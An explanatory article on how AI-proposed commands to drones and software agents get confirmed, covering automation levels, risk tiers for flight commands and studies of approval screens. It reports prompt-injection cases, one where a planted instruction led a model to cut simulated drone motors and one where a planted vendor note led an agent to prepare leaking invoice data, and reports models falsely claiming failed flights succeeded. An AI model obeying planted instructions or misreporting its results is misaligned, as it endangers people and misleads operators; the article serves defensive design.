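# Confirming commands proposed by AI: preview panels, one-tap approval and automatic confirmation for drones and software agents

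## How an AI proposal becomes a command, and who can stop it

When an AI system turns a person's request into commands for a machine, the confirmation step determines whether those commands run. A person may read the proposal and press a button to approve it, a fixed rule may let some commands through, or the commands may run after a few seconds unless the person objects. Designers have to decide how confirmation works in software agents, which are programs that use a language model to operate a computer, and more recently in products that let people fly drones by typing or speaking.

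An AI-proposed action is a command, or a sequence of commands, that an AI system has drawn up but that has not yet run. The operator is the person responsible for the vehicle or account the command acts on. Drone operators use a ground control station, the software on the ground that sends commands and displays the aircraft's state. The autopilot is the software on the aircraft that keeps it stable and carries out the commands. Explicit approval is a deliberate act by a person without which the command does not run. Auto-confirmation covers every case in which a command runs without such an act.

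In April 2026 the drone maker DJI (2026) added an assistant named Copilot to FlightHub 2, its software for managing drone operations. One of the company's sample requests is "Fly to waypoint 3 and hover for visual inspection." Copilot interprets the request, reads the drone's status and the points marked on the project map, breaks the task into steps and executes them. The announcement does not mention anyone approving the steps before Copilot executes them.

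In an invented example, one operator at a solar farm has four drones in docks and asks an AI assistant to check the north gate. The assistant proposes that drone 2 take off to 40 m, fly to the gate, turn its camera, take three photos, return and land. The operator gave the place and the purpose, and the assistant chose the drone, the height and the number of photos.

### From the request to the aircraft

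In the first stage, the AI interprets the pilot's request. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs, or drones) called NELV, in which the language model only interprets the request and conventional algorithms plan the flight. If a pilot asks to check all forests within 5 km of Purdue University, the model fills in four fields: a starting point, a target, a range of 5,000 m and a number of drones. The pilot didn't specify how many drones to use, so the system fills in that number itself. When the pilot adds that five drones are available, the model changes only that field.

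Interpretation goes wrong fairly often. Yuan and colleagues tested eight language models on a public collection of task-oriented dialogues, used here as a stand-in for drone requests. The models filled in between 70% and 87% of the values correctly. At the solar farm, an error like this might mean the wrong gate, and every later stage would proceed with it.

Next, software turns the interpretation into a list of commands. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) connected language models to two common autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, through a server that offers 98 functions, called tools. The model picks a tool such as "take off" and supplies the details, and a program on the ground calls that tool. The north gate request would yield at least six commands, or more if the software lists preparing the motors separately.

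Confirmation comes third, and existing systems place it differently. In NELV, the pilot approves the flight three times, in increasingly concrete form. The pilot accepts a flight plan in words and clicks Plan Route, accepts the route on the map and clicks Plan Path, then approves the detailed path and clicks Upload Path. The server that Ramos Silva and Burke built does not ask a person to confirm. Fixed checks screen every command against altitude, speed, position and other limits. For destructive commands, the server also sends the language model an "are you sure?" message and a one-time code, which the model must return. No person sees the message. When the researchers planted an instruction to cut the motors, a model that followed it returned the code and cut the motors of the simulated aircraft. This kind of confirmation catches accidents and forged codes, but it is not explicit approval.

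The ground control station, or a server doing the same job, then sends the command over a radio or network link. Many drones use MAVLink, a shared protocol that carries commands to the drone and sends back telemetry, such as position and battery readings. Software can send commands one at a time or send a whole flight plan at once. With a whole plan, the flight can continue if contact with the model is lost, but an operator who has approved the plan must send a new command to interrupt it. If the operator approves each command separately, withholding the next approval is enough to stop the mission.

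Last, the autopilot executes the command and reports back. The report needs careful reading because accepting a command is different from completing it. Ramos Silva and Burke counted 124 failed flights in their trials, and in 62 of them the model reported to the operator that the flight had succeeded. In 34 of those 62, the false claim originated with the model. In five, the server had wrongly reported that the mission was complete. In the other 23, the server had returned a true message that could be mistaken for confirmation that the flight was complete, most often the word "success" after the autopilot had accepted a movement command but before the aircraft had moved. An operator at the solar farm who reads "takeoff successful" therefore can't tell from the message alone whether drone 2 is at 40 m or still in its dock, but the aircraft's telemetry can show which.

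### The basic flight commands

Seven commands account for most of what follows.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Arming | Enables the motors, so that the aircraft can respond to a takeoff command. |
| Takeoff | The aircraft leaves the ground and climbs to a set height. |
| Waypoint | The aircraft flies to a point defined by longitude, latitude and altitude. |
| Hover | A multirotor, a drone with several upward-facing propellers, holds its position in the air. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover and has to circle. |
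| Return to launch | The aircraft flies back to the place it took off from and usually lands there. |
| Landing | The aircraft descends to the ground, where the autopilot commonly disarms the motors. |
| Motor cut | The motors stop at once, so an airborne multirotor falls. |

Hover, landing and return to launch are recovery commands, meant to bring the vehicle to a safer state. Motor cut is also an emergency command, but it does not make people under the drone any safer. Takeoff is different because a drone can usually wait safely on the ground, but its battery runs down once it is in the air.

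### Who can stop a flight under way

Once drone 2 is in the air, the confirmation step is over and other safeguards apply. The operator can order a return or a landing from the ground control station. Software can enforce a geofence, a boundary that the aircraft may not cross. In the simulated trials of Ramos Silva and Burke, models commanded a flight beyond the fence in 62 cases, and the server refused every one. The autopilot also has its own failsafes, such as landing when the radio link drops. On the real test flights, a safety pilot also held a radio kill switch that acted directly on the autopilot, bypassing the server and the model.

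Asking the AI assistant to stop is the weakest of these options. The median time for one model turn ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, and there was no upper limit on how long a turn could take. A drone flying at 10 m/s covers 6 to 31 m in that median time. An emergency stop requested through the model needs at least one turn, and a motor cut needs two. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that safety-critical stops belong in independent mechanisms with fixed behaviour, beneath the language model. A stop button at the solar farm should therefore send its command straight to the ground control station, not through the chat.

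### Consent and exception

The vocabulary for who decides comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people control remote vehicles and their manipulator arms at different degrees of automation, and set out a scale of ten levels. The scale's wording has since changed slightly. The version below follows *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, which took it from later work by Sheridan and others. It runs from least automation to most.

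| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of action alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the selection down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative |
| 5 | Executes an action upon user approval |
| 6 | Allows the user a limited time to veto before executing an action |
| 7 | Executes an action and then informs the user |
| 8 | Informs the user afterwards only if the user asks |
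| 9 | Informs the user afterwards only if the system decides it is necessary |
| 10 | Acts autonomously without human intervention |

Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* matches level 5 to management by consent, in which the machine acts only after a person agrees, and level 6 to management by exception, in which it acts unless a person objects. In the paper's simulation of management by exception, a coloured box appeared beside a drone's timeline up to 30 seconds before the drone armed or fired a weapon, and the operator could use the box to veto the action.

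The two arrangements can show an operator the same proposal and the same buttons, but they differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. Suppose the assistant proposes the flight to the north gate just as the operator turns away to answer the telephone. Under consent, drone 2 stays in its dock, and any intruder at the gate goes unseen. Under exception, the drone takes off when the grace period, the fixed time in which the operator can object, runs out, even if a technician is standing beside the dock. The choice between levels 5 and 6 therefore determines which of these failures can result from inattention.

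Management by consent also adds to the operator's work. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) point out in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* that it can overload an operator who must approve every task for several aircraft. Management by exception reduces that load but makes operators more likely to trust the machine without checking it. Experiments comparing the two with drone operators have given mixed results.

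The step from level 4 to level 5 also matters, though it gets less attention. At level 4 the assistant recommends a flight and the operator has to enter it. At level 5 one tap, the lightest form of explicit approval, starts the whole sequence. The FAA standard advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action, which is level 4. By that advice, one-tap approval is too much automation for the riskiest commands. The standard dates from 2003 and covers automated systems in general, not drone assistants specifically, but it gives reason to doubt that an approval button is the most cautious option.

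### "In the loop", "on the loop" and other scales

People who build these systems more often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". "In the loop" usually means level 5, as when Cummings, Bruni and colleagues write that management by consent keeps operators in the loop at all times. For software agents, Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a component that pauses an agent before it calls a tool so that a person can approve the call. The same component lets calls to allowed or trusted tools run without a pause, so an agent with a human "in the loop" may still take many actions that nobody approved.

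"On the loop" is vaguer. It generally refers to a person who watches and steps in when needed, which fits both level 6 and level 7, where the person learns of the action only after it has begun. The standards body ASTM doesn't use the phrase but describes a related arrangement in which one person safely oversees numerous aircraft and handles only what the automation cannot process on its own. That person may have no chance to veto an ordinary takeoff. A reader who sees a system described as "on the loop" still has to find out whether it notifies the person before or after it acts.

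In its review of aviation law, the UK's Law Commission (2024) uses a different, existing definition, under which an operation is autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene. By that definition, the solar-farm flight would not be autonomous under either consent or exception, as long as the operator could still call the drone back.

Yuan and colleagues propose a five-level scale for language models that fly drones. At level 1 the model only parses the request. At level 2 it also chooses the sequence of places to visit, and at level 3 the detailed path between them. At level 4 it plans the complete trajectory, including takeoff and landing, and controls the flight remotely while a safety pilot supervises. At level 5 it flies the mission without further intervention and can ask a person for help. They put their own system at level 1.

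This scale measures how much of the work the model does, whereas levels 5 and 6 of the older scale concern permission. The two can vary separately, so a model's planning ability does not by itself determine how much approval to require. The solar-farm assistant ranks well above a parser because it chooses the drone, the height and the camera actions, but it can still wait for a tap before anything moves. A model that only parses requests could feed a system that launches drones immediately, without waiting for approval.

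A system can also use different levels of automation for different tasks. Cummings and Mitchell divide drone control into three nested loops, which keep the aircraft stable, navigate it, and manage the mission and its sensors. They criticise earlier experiments for assigning one level of automation to all three. The autopilot corrects the motors hundreds of times a second, too often for anyone to approve each correction. For commands above that layer, designers can choose a different level for each one. The solar-farm operator might approve the takeoff explicitly, have a few seconds to veto a change of route, and let the camera turn without approval.

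A common rule settles part of this choice in advance by always requiring explicit approval for takeoff, emergency commands and commands to several vehicles. For the flight to the north gate, the rule requires a tap before drone 2 leaves its dock, which seems reasonable. But applied literally, it also requires a tap before the same drone can make an emergency landing.

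## Sorting commands by risk

Risk tiers group commands by the effect each would have, and every command in a tier follows the same confirmation rule. Grouping commands by kind instead can produce bad rules, such as one that requires a tap before an emergency landing. Designers need to assign the tiers before they design any screens, because a command's tier determines whether a screen appears.

People who supervise software agents already do some sorting by risk in their heads. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. The practitioners decided whether to grant permission based on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and where the agent was running. They set firmer limits around sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions. Drone operators may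 weigh these factors differently, but they have less time to do so while an aircraft is in the air, which is a good reason to sort commands beforehand.

### The criteria

The first criterion for sorting commands by risk is whether anyone can undo the effect. An operator can turn a camera back, but nobody can restore erased flight logs or recall a photo once someone outside the company has received it. Flight is only partly reversible, because the operator can bring the drone back but can't undo what happened on the way. Calling drone 2 back from the north gate does not repair a fence it has hit or recharge its battery.

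Severity means the worst plausible outcome of a command. Almost any flight could injure somebody through some chain of failures, so a designer who rates the worst imaginable outcome will put every flight command in the top tier. The worst plausible result of turning the camera at the solar farm is a missed photo or a picture of a neighbour's garden. The worst plausible result of cutting the motors above a footpath is that the aircraft falls and hits someone.

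Reach is the number of people or vehicles a command affects. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, calls it "blast radius". Adding a private calendar entry affects one person, while rescheduling a meeting and notifying the invitees affects all of them. On the solar farm, a wrong height causes one error if the command goes to one drone, but four simultaneous errors if it goes to all four.

Reversibility, severity and reach measure the harm a command could do if it is a mistake, but when time is short, waiting for approval can also do harm if the command is right. If drone 2 is nearly out of battery, waiting 40 seconds for a tap to approve a landing may be worse than landing in a slightly poor spot. A designer who adds points for urgency to a command's risk score will therefore require approval where delay does the most harm.

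The remaining criterion is how much a command's risk depends on the current state. A 10 m descent is trivial from 80 m but causes a crash from 8 m. Reading a battery level is harmless in any state, so the designer can set its risk tier once.

Averaging the criteria is a poor way to combine them. Erasing a crashed drone's logs injures nobody and affects one vehicle, so the average would be low even though evidence about the crash would be permanently lost. It is safer to use the current state to assign separate tiers for reversibility, severity and reach, then apply the highest, with a separate exception for recovery commands when time is short. Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) add in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that, under any scoring method, a score can determine how much scrutiny a permitted action gets but should not replace a fixed prohibition.

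### Why a command's name is not enough

The drone server that Ramos Silva and Burke built has an "emergency stop" tool that can land the drone, return it to its launch point or cut its motors, depending on the mode. Landing and return need no confirmation code, and the server doesn't limit how often a model can request them. Cutting the motors does need a code, but the researchers added that check only after a simulated trial in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had received a planted instruction, called the tool in that mode and the command ran. The drone was on the ground and disarmed, so nothing moved. A designer who assigns one risk tier to the whole tool must either allow motor cuts without confirmation or delay emergency landings.

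Software tools have the same problem. Younesi assigns the tier to the call (the tool together with its arguments), because deleting emails that match a narrow filter is less risky than deleting them with no filter. *CARE* (2026) is a system that checks an agent's shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) before they run. It starts with the first word of the command and uses seven further classifiers for words with more than one use. For example, "find" normally only searches for files, but with certain arguments it runs another program on whatever it finds.

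Sorting commands by keyword alone can misjudge their risk. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses keyword groups, which it describes as a heuristic, to place 920 tools in a low-risk tier, 27 in a medium tier and 21 in a high tier. A tool named "run-code" is in the medium tier and one named "python_exec" is in the high tier, although both names suggest running arbitrary code. Access to financial data counts as low risk because it is read-only, though few account holders would accept that rating.

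A command's risk also depends on the state of the machine, which its arguments don't describe. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) examines plain-language commands to industrial controllers for a conveyor, a mixing tank, a safety door and a filling station. It labels 49 of 209 commands harmless on the assumption that the guards were intact and the interlocks (conditions that must hold before a machine may move) were satisfied. The language models tested received only text, with no information about either. A separate experiment used 35 commands in 50 combinations of command and machine state, of which 33 were unsafe and 17 safe. Fifteen of the commands appeared in two states each, and in twelve of those pairs only one variable differed. When the same words are safe in one state and unsafe in another, as with "descend 10 m", a classifier that reads only the words cannot tell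 the two cases apart, however capable the model.

For drones, *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) proposes treating the operator's input as a request for a manoeuvre, not a direct order. Each manoeuvre has conditions that must hold before it starts, while it runs and when it ends. For example, a descent at the solar farm might start only if the target height is at least 15 m above the ground, and continue only while position data keep arriving.

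### When harmless steps add up

A command can pass every check on its arguments and state and still complete a harmful sequence of actions. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email. A policy may permit each step, but together they can leak the file.

Some sequences of drone commands are easier to catch because their effect builds up in the aircraft's own state. If an assistant proposes four descents of 10 m from a height of 40 m, a check on the current height will stop the last one, and perhaps the third. Other effects build up in places a flight check does not cover. If the assistant raises the height limit from 60 m to 120 m and then proposes a climb to 100 m, the climb passes because it is under the new limit. If it photographs the gate at the same hour every day for a week and then sends the pictures to a contractor, the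 set might show when the guard is absent, even though no single photo does.

A designer can deal with the height limit by giving any command that loosens a check the same tier as the most dangerous action it makes possible. The photos are harder to deal with. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of access-control mechanism on whether they limit what an agent can accumulate over a whole task, and found partial coverage in two and none in the other eight. The drone server uses a cruder defence that limits how often a client can repeat a destructive command, but this doesn't catch a harmful combination of different commands. For now, the sorting software can at least give a whole plan a tier no lower than that of its riskiest step, and the preview panel can show the operator the combined effect.

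### Tier schemes compared

The fixed checks in Ramos Silva and Burke's server include a command's "criticality tier", which reflects how dangerous the command is, as well as the client's permissions, the vehicle's state and the rate of calls. Cutting the motors, disarming in the air, erasing logs and writing a safety-relevant setting all need confirmation. Ramos Silva and Burke do not list takeoff among their examples. No confirmation code overrides the geofence or the height limit, so even a command in a mild tier can fail. Keeping these limits separate from confirmation is useful because approval is for commands that might be right, which excludes a flight to a point outside the geofence.

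ADOS MCP, an open-source drone server listed in the tool directory Glama, takes a simpler approach. It assigns each tool a safety class. Flight actions (arming, disarming, takeoff, mode changes, landing and return to launch) and destructive actions need a typed confirmation and a signal that an operator is present. This list is easy to audit, but it puts landing in the same class as takeoff, which is too coarse for cases like the emergency-landing example. The project does account for one kind of context by waiving some requirements in simulation. Before granting the waiver, the server queries the flight controller to check that it is a simulator, and does not start if it is not.

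Surapani and colleagues propose three risk tiers for tool-using agents in general, based on a review of 89 sources. Low-risk reads go ahead with narrow credentials and a log entry. For medium-risk operations, the server that holds the resource runs a check. External messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software deployments need fresh approval from the person. Their risk factors also include whether untrusted text influenced the proposal, which flight criteria tend to miss. A waypoint that the solar-farm operator typed deserves more trust than the same waypoint taken from a stranger's email, even though the drone would fly the same route. Surapani and colleagues didn't test the tiers on users.

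Younesi uses four risk tiers. Searching a calendar is in the lowest because it changes nothing. Drafting an email without sending it is in the second because it is reversible and has little impact. Sending that email to an outsider is in the third, and permanently deleting a file is in the fourth. Younesi describes the scheme as a research annotation, not a security standard. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) has five levels, from read-only tools to tools capable of large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe loss of privacy. Extra levels are useful for confirmation only if they change how a command is confirmed, so two tiers that both require one tap can be merged.

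Consequence categories describe actions by their effect on the user's life instead of ranking them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, uses four: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. A user sets "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, although in Yan's user study such rules blocked fewer unrequested actions than case-by-case approval did. Most people will find "send something out" clearer than "tier 3", but the categories do not distinguish deleting a blurred photo from deleting a year of flight logs. None of the four covers a drone taking off, so a drone product would need to add movement as a category and then rank commands within it.

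The system also has more options than asking or not asking for confirmation. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze et al., 2026) defines seven possible decisions for voice commands in cars: execute the command, refuse it, request confirmation, ask for missing information, leave the operation to the driver's own controls, start an emergency response, or report that the car has no such function. Several of these also apply to drones. If the solar farm has two north gates, for example, the assistant should ask which one the operator means, because an approval button under its best guess would make it easy to confirm the wrong gate.

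### How well a language model sorts tools

A person can sort the drone server's 98 tools by hand. Automatic sorting becomes attractive when an agent discovers new tools while it runs, as many software agents do and a drone platform with third-party extensions might.

To test this, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers and chose 120 for evaluation, including many ambiguous or high-stakes ones. Three people labelled each tool by what it can do, how sensitive its data are, and whether it affects anything beyond the user's own environment. They agreed closely, with coefficients of 0.88 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled the tools from their names, descriptions and input formats alone. Yan refined the model's instructions using 20 of the tools, then tested the model on the other 100 without changing the instructions further.

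On those unseen tools, the model's full set of action labels matched the human set exactly in 69.0% of cases. When only the main action had to match, agreement was 90.0%. Agreement was 77.8% for data sensitivity and 86.9% for effects on others. Simpler methods did worse. Over all 120 tools, keyword matching produced exactly the human set of action labels in 43.3% of cases, against 72.5% for the model. The gap was smaller for the main action, at 78.3% against 90.0%.

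The gap between 69.0% and 90.0% matters because a secondary label can identify the risky action. For example, a hypothetical tool might save a flight report and also email it to a mailing list. If a model labels the tool only "create", it has identified the main action, but a rule about sending information would not apply.

Yan also simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. Using the model's labels, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. When Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, the action labels for five of them varied between runs. Ten clear tools received the same labels every time. These error rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary set of tools, because the test set was deliberately hard. Yan did not test misleading descriptions, however, so errors may be more common in a hostile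 set. The classifier also doesn't receive the arguments of a particular call, so even with a perfect score it could not sort the 10 m descent. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

Using more models helps with only some errors. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, three language models label each tool separately and people audit the broad disagreements. This audit misses any mistake that all three models share, because it produces no disagreement.

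### Unknown and uncertain cases

Unknown and low-confidence commands should go to the operator, because a dangerous command placed in too low a tier runs before anyone has looked at it, while a harmless one placed in too high a tier only adds a tap. Yan's system sends a command to the operator whenever a rule is missing, the classifier fails or returns an invalid answer, or the classifier's confidence is below 0.6.

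The confidence threshold helped little. Only three of the 120 tools fell below it. Sending these to the user cut the share of tools that could get past the "never" rule without review from 14% to 11%, but raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. The model made most of the remaining errors with high confidence. Designers should therefore also send the user any command that isn't on a human-checked list.

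*CARE* treats unknown commands differently. It gives each class of shell command a danger score between 0 and 1, and any command outside its list of roughly 250 gets 0.35, between the 0.15 for ordinary local file changes and the 0.40 for downloads from the internet. This middling score reduces the number of confirmation prompts, but a command's absence from the list is no evidence that it is fairly safe. The score is therefore a weak basis for letting an unfamiliar command run on a drone, where it could start the motors.

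Asking a person to approve an unknown command helps only if the operator can find out what it does, and an operator who cannot should decline it. Recovery commands also need an exception. When telemetry is out of date, Ramos Silva and Burke's server refuses commands that add energy or start motion but keeps recovery commands available. If a drone's exact position is unknown, climbing is risky, but so is making it wait for permission to land.

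### A tier table for the solar farm

The table below extends Surapani and colleagues' three tiers to the flight to the north gate and other commands the assistant might propose at the same site. It is an illustration that nobody has tested with operators. Low-risk commands run and leave a log entry. Medium-risk commands run if they pass fixed checks on height, route, battery and geofence, and the operator sees them. High-risk commands wait for explicit approval, and critical ones also need a second deliberate step, such as typing the drone's number. Recovery commands run at once and notify the operator. Blocked commands do not run, even if someone approves them.

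| Command | Arguments and state | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry | All four drones | Low | It changes nothing on the aircraft. |
| Arm | Drone 2, in its dock | High | The propellers could injure a technician beside the dock. |
| Takeoff | Drone 2, to 40 m | High | The drone was safe on the ground and now puts people and property at risk. |
| Waypoint | Drone 2, north gate, 40 m, inside the geofence | Medium | Software can check the route, and the operator can redirect the drone. |
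| Turn camera | Drone 2, towards the gate | Low | The operator can turn it back, and the view stays on the site. |
| Take photos | Three, stored on the site's own server | Low | The operator can delete them later. |
| Send photos | Three, to an outside security firm | High | Nobody can recall them. |
| Hover | Drone 2, in clear air | Recovery | It gives the operator time to think. |
| Return to launch | Drone 2, clear route, dock free | Recovery | It ends the flight, and waiting drains the battery. |
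| Landing | Drone 2, above its free dock | Recovery | It removes the risk of a fall. |
| Descend by 10 m | Drone 2, at 80 m | Medium | The drone ends at 70 m, well clear of the ground. |
| Descend by 10 m | Drone 2, at 8 m | Blocked | The drone would hit the ground. |
| Disarm | Drone 2, landed in its dock | Low | The flight is over, and the dock becomes safer to approach. |
| Disarm | Drone 2, at 40 m | Critical | The motors stop and the drone falls. |
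| Motor cut | Drone 2, at 40 m | Critical | The drone falls, and nobody can stop the fall. |
| Takeoff | Drones 1 to 4, to 40 m | Critical | One wrong argument affects four aircraft. |
| Change a setting | Height limit, from 60 m to 120 m | Critical | It weakens a check on every later command. |
| Erase logs | Drone 2 | Critical | Nobody can restore the record of its flights. |
| Unrecognised command | Any | High | Its effect is unknown, so the operator decides. |

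Descending and disarming each appear twice, with the same drone and arguments but at different heights. Software that assigns their tiers therefore needs a current altitude reading, and without one it should assign the higher-risk tier. The tiers apply only to commands the assistant proposes. An operator who reaches for the radio kill switch has already decided, so the switch should work without a confirmation prompt.

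The flight to the north gate, treated as one plan, is in the high tier because it includes arming and takeoff. One approval can cover all the steps, since no other step requires stricter approval. If the assistant adds a final step that erases the logs to free up storage, the whole plan becomes critical.

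## What the preview panel must show

The flight to the north gate is in the high tier, so drone 2 stays in its dock until the operator approves the plan. The preview panel is the part of the screen that shows the operator a proposed action and its expected effect before the action runs. Some systems show little more than the commands. *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments* (2026) describes a model that turns a request into lines of code, which the system sends to a simulated drone once the user confirms. At the solar farm, such a line might contain a latitude, a longitude and the number 40. Few operators could tell from it whether the point is the north gate or the south gate, whether the 40 m is measured from the ground at the gate or from the dock, or whether the battery will last.

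### What a reviewer needs

An operator judges a proposal by comparing what they asked for with what will happen. The panel must therefore show the original request, the exact command, its predicted effect, and the evidence behind the prediction.

The panel should show the request in the operator's own words, because the assistant's paraphrase may already contain a mistake. If the assistant has confused two gates, its heading "Inspect gate N2" will match its route to gate N2, even though the operator asked for a different gate. Marking which values the operator gave and which the assistant chose also helps, since nobody has reviewed the assistant's choices yet.

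The panel should take the command and its arguments from the software that will send them, since a model's account of its own actions can be wrong. In Ramos Silva and Burke's simulated flights, models reported success to the operator after half of the failures.

Even an accurate command may not reveal its effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who has an agent check suppliers' invoices and report "summary totals only" to an outside auditor. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

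The proposed Cumulative Consent Ledger is an approval screen that quotes the user's restriction exactly and shows the file's history beside a card listing the tool, file and recipient. A single statement directly above the buttons explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the two logged events that support this statement. The screen does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the statement with the restriction.

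### Four approval screens compared

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger against three other screens with 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer judged 12 proposals from an AI agent, six harmless and six that broke the user's restrictions, which gave 960 decisions in total. The tasks covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. The plain prompt briefly described the next action, and the detailed prompt added the exact arguments. The log added the user's original restriction and every recorded event in time order. The ledger contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant ones.

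| Screen | Forbidden proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The first column of figures is the unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful or forbidden proposals that reviewers approve. Most of the improvement came from extra information. Of the 120 forbidden proposals on each screen, reviewers approved 66 with the plain prompt, 39 with the log and 29 with the ledger.

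The gain from organization alone is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger's unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than the log's. Under their model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between 19.7 points lower and 3.8 points higher (the 95% credible interval), so the ledger could reduce unsafe approvals substantially or increase them slightly. The evidence that the ledger is faster to use than the log is a little stronger. It saved an estimated 5.4 seconds, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

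Better screens also had drawbacks. Reviewers were more cautious about harmless proposals too, approving 103 of 120 with the ledger compared with 110 with the plain prompt. The median decision took about twice as long, and participants rated the work as much more demanding. Half a minute is reasonable before a launch, while the drone sits in its dock, but it could be too long for a landing on a low battery.

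With either the ledger or the log, reviewers approved seven of 30 proposals whose violations depended on a chain of steps. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress such a chain too much and that a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. For a drone plan that raises the height limit and then climbs, the panel should show both steps together, with the old limit beside the new one.

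The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and none of them was flying a drone. Half of the proposals they saw were malicious, a far larger share than a drone operator would see. When bad proposals are rare, unsafe approvals could rise because of approval fatigue, the decline in care as a person answers many prompts. The ranking of the four screens may well carry over to drones, but the percentages should not be treated as forecasts.

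The participants also saw only correct statements of consequence, which a real system has to work out for itself. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records an agent's actions and tracks which files came from which. In a separate test, it flagged 107 of 120 forbidden actions, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to decide on the other six. It caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 51 when part of the record was missing. Reviewers who rely on a statement like the ledger's could therefore approve a harmful action because the monitor missed something. The researchers propose testing this next by showing people deliberately wrong summaries.

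The same monitor can block actions without asking anyone. In a test with two small language models as agents, it blocked every action it flagged or could not judge. Unauthorized effects fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other, in 120 malicious runs each. With blocking, each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. This result supports keeping fixed limits, such as the geofence, outside the approval step.

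### Explanations that raise false confidence

A panel can show a lot of accurate information and still make a bad plan look sound. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, a system that uses a web browser on a person's behalf and displays its plan, its actions and screenshots. In the first study, participants found this record wordy and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. One participant, ordering pizza with two side dishes, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

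The second study compared three ways of summarizing finished tasks. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary built around the task's specification. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A process can look reasonable and still produce a wrong answer if one step goes wrong, and a summary of the process hides that step.

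For the final study, the researchers designed a screen that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (0.85). The samples were small and the participants were checking finished answers, so the result may not hold for proposed commands. Even so, it gives designers reason to be cautious about judging a panel by how quickly or confidently people use it.

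Experiments with uncrewed vehicles are closer to the solar farm and had more encouraging results. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students judge an automated adviser's choice between two vehicles for each of 200 missions. The adviser was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, students saw how the adviser ranked the importance of speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. In the other half, they also saw how it made its calculations, which environmental factors it considered, and how it expected these to affect each plan. With the fuller display, they decided faster and more accurately and reported less workload. Both displays drew each vehicle's path on a map, so the experiment does not measure how much the map helped.

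Tatasciore and colleagues also tested a label that rated the adviser as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The label made no overall difference. When it showed lower confidence, students rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good advice. A line such as "AI confidence: 94%" is therefore a poor use of panel space. The operator can do more with the reason for the doubt, for example that the map has two points named "north gate".

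Other studies of vehicle control differ on how much explanations help. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, reports experiments in which people given more information accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones. But Tatasciore and colleagues cite two of their own earlier experiments in which extra information made people more inclined to agree with the adviser, and a third, by another team, in which people became worse at telling good advice from bad. In Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues' *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, although participants seemed to study the information more closely without one.

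An explanation plausibly helps when it contains something the operator can check, such as a predicted battery level, and does harm when it is mainly an argument for the plan. The experiments do not settle this. If it is true, the panel should probably show predicted results first and keep the model's reasoning behind a link.

### What to show before a flight

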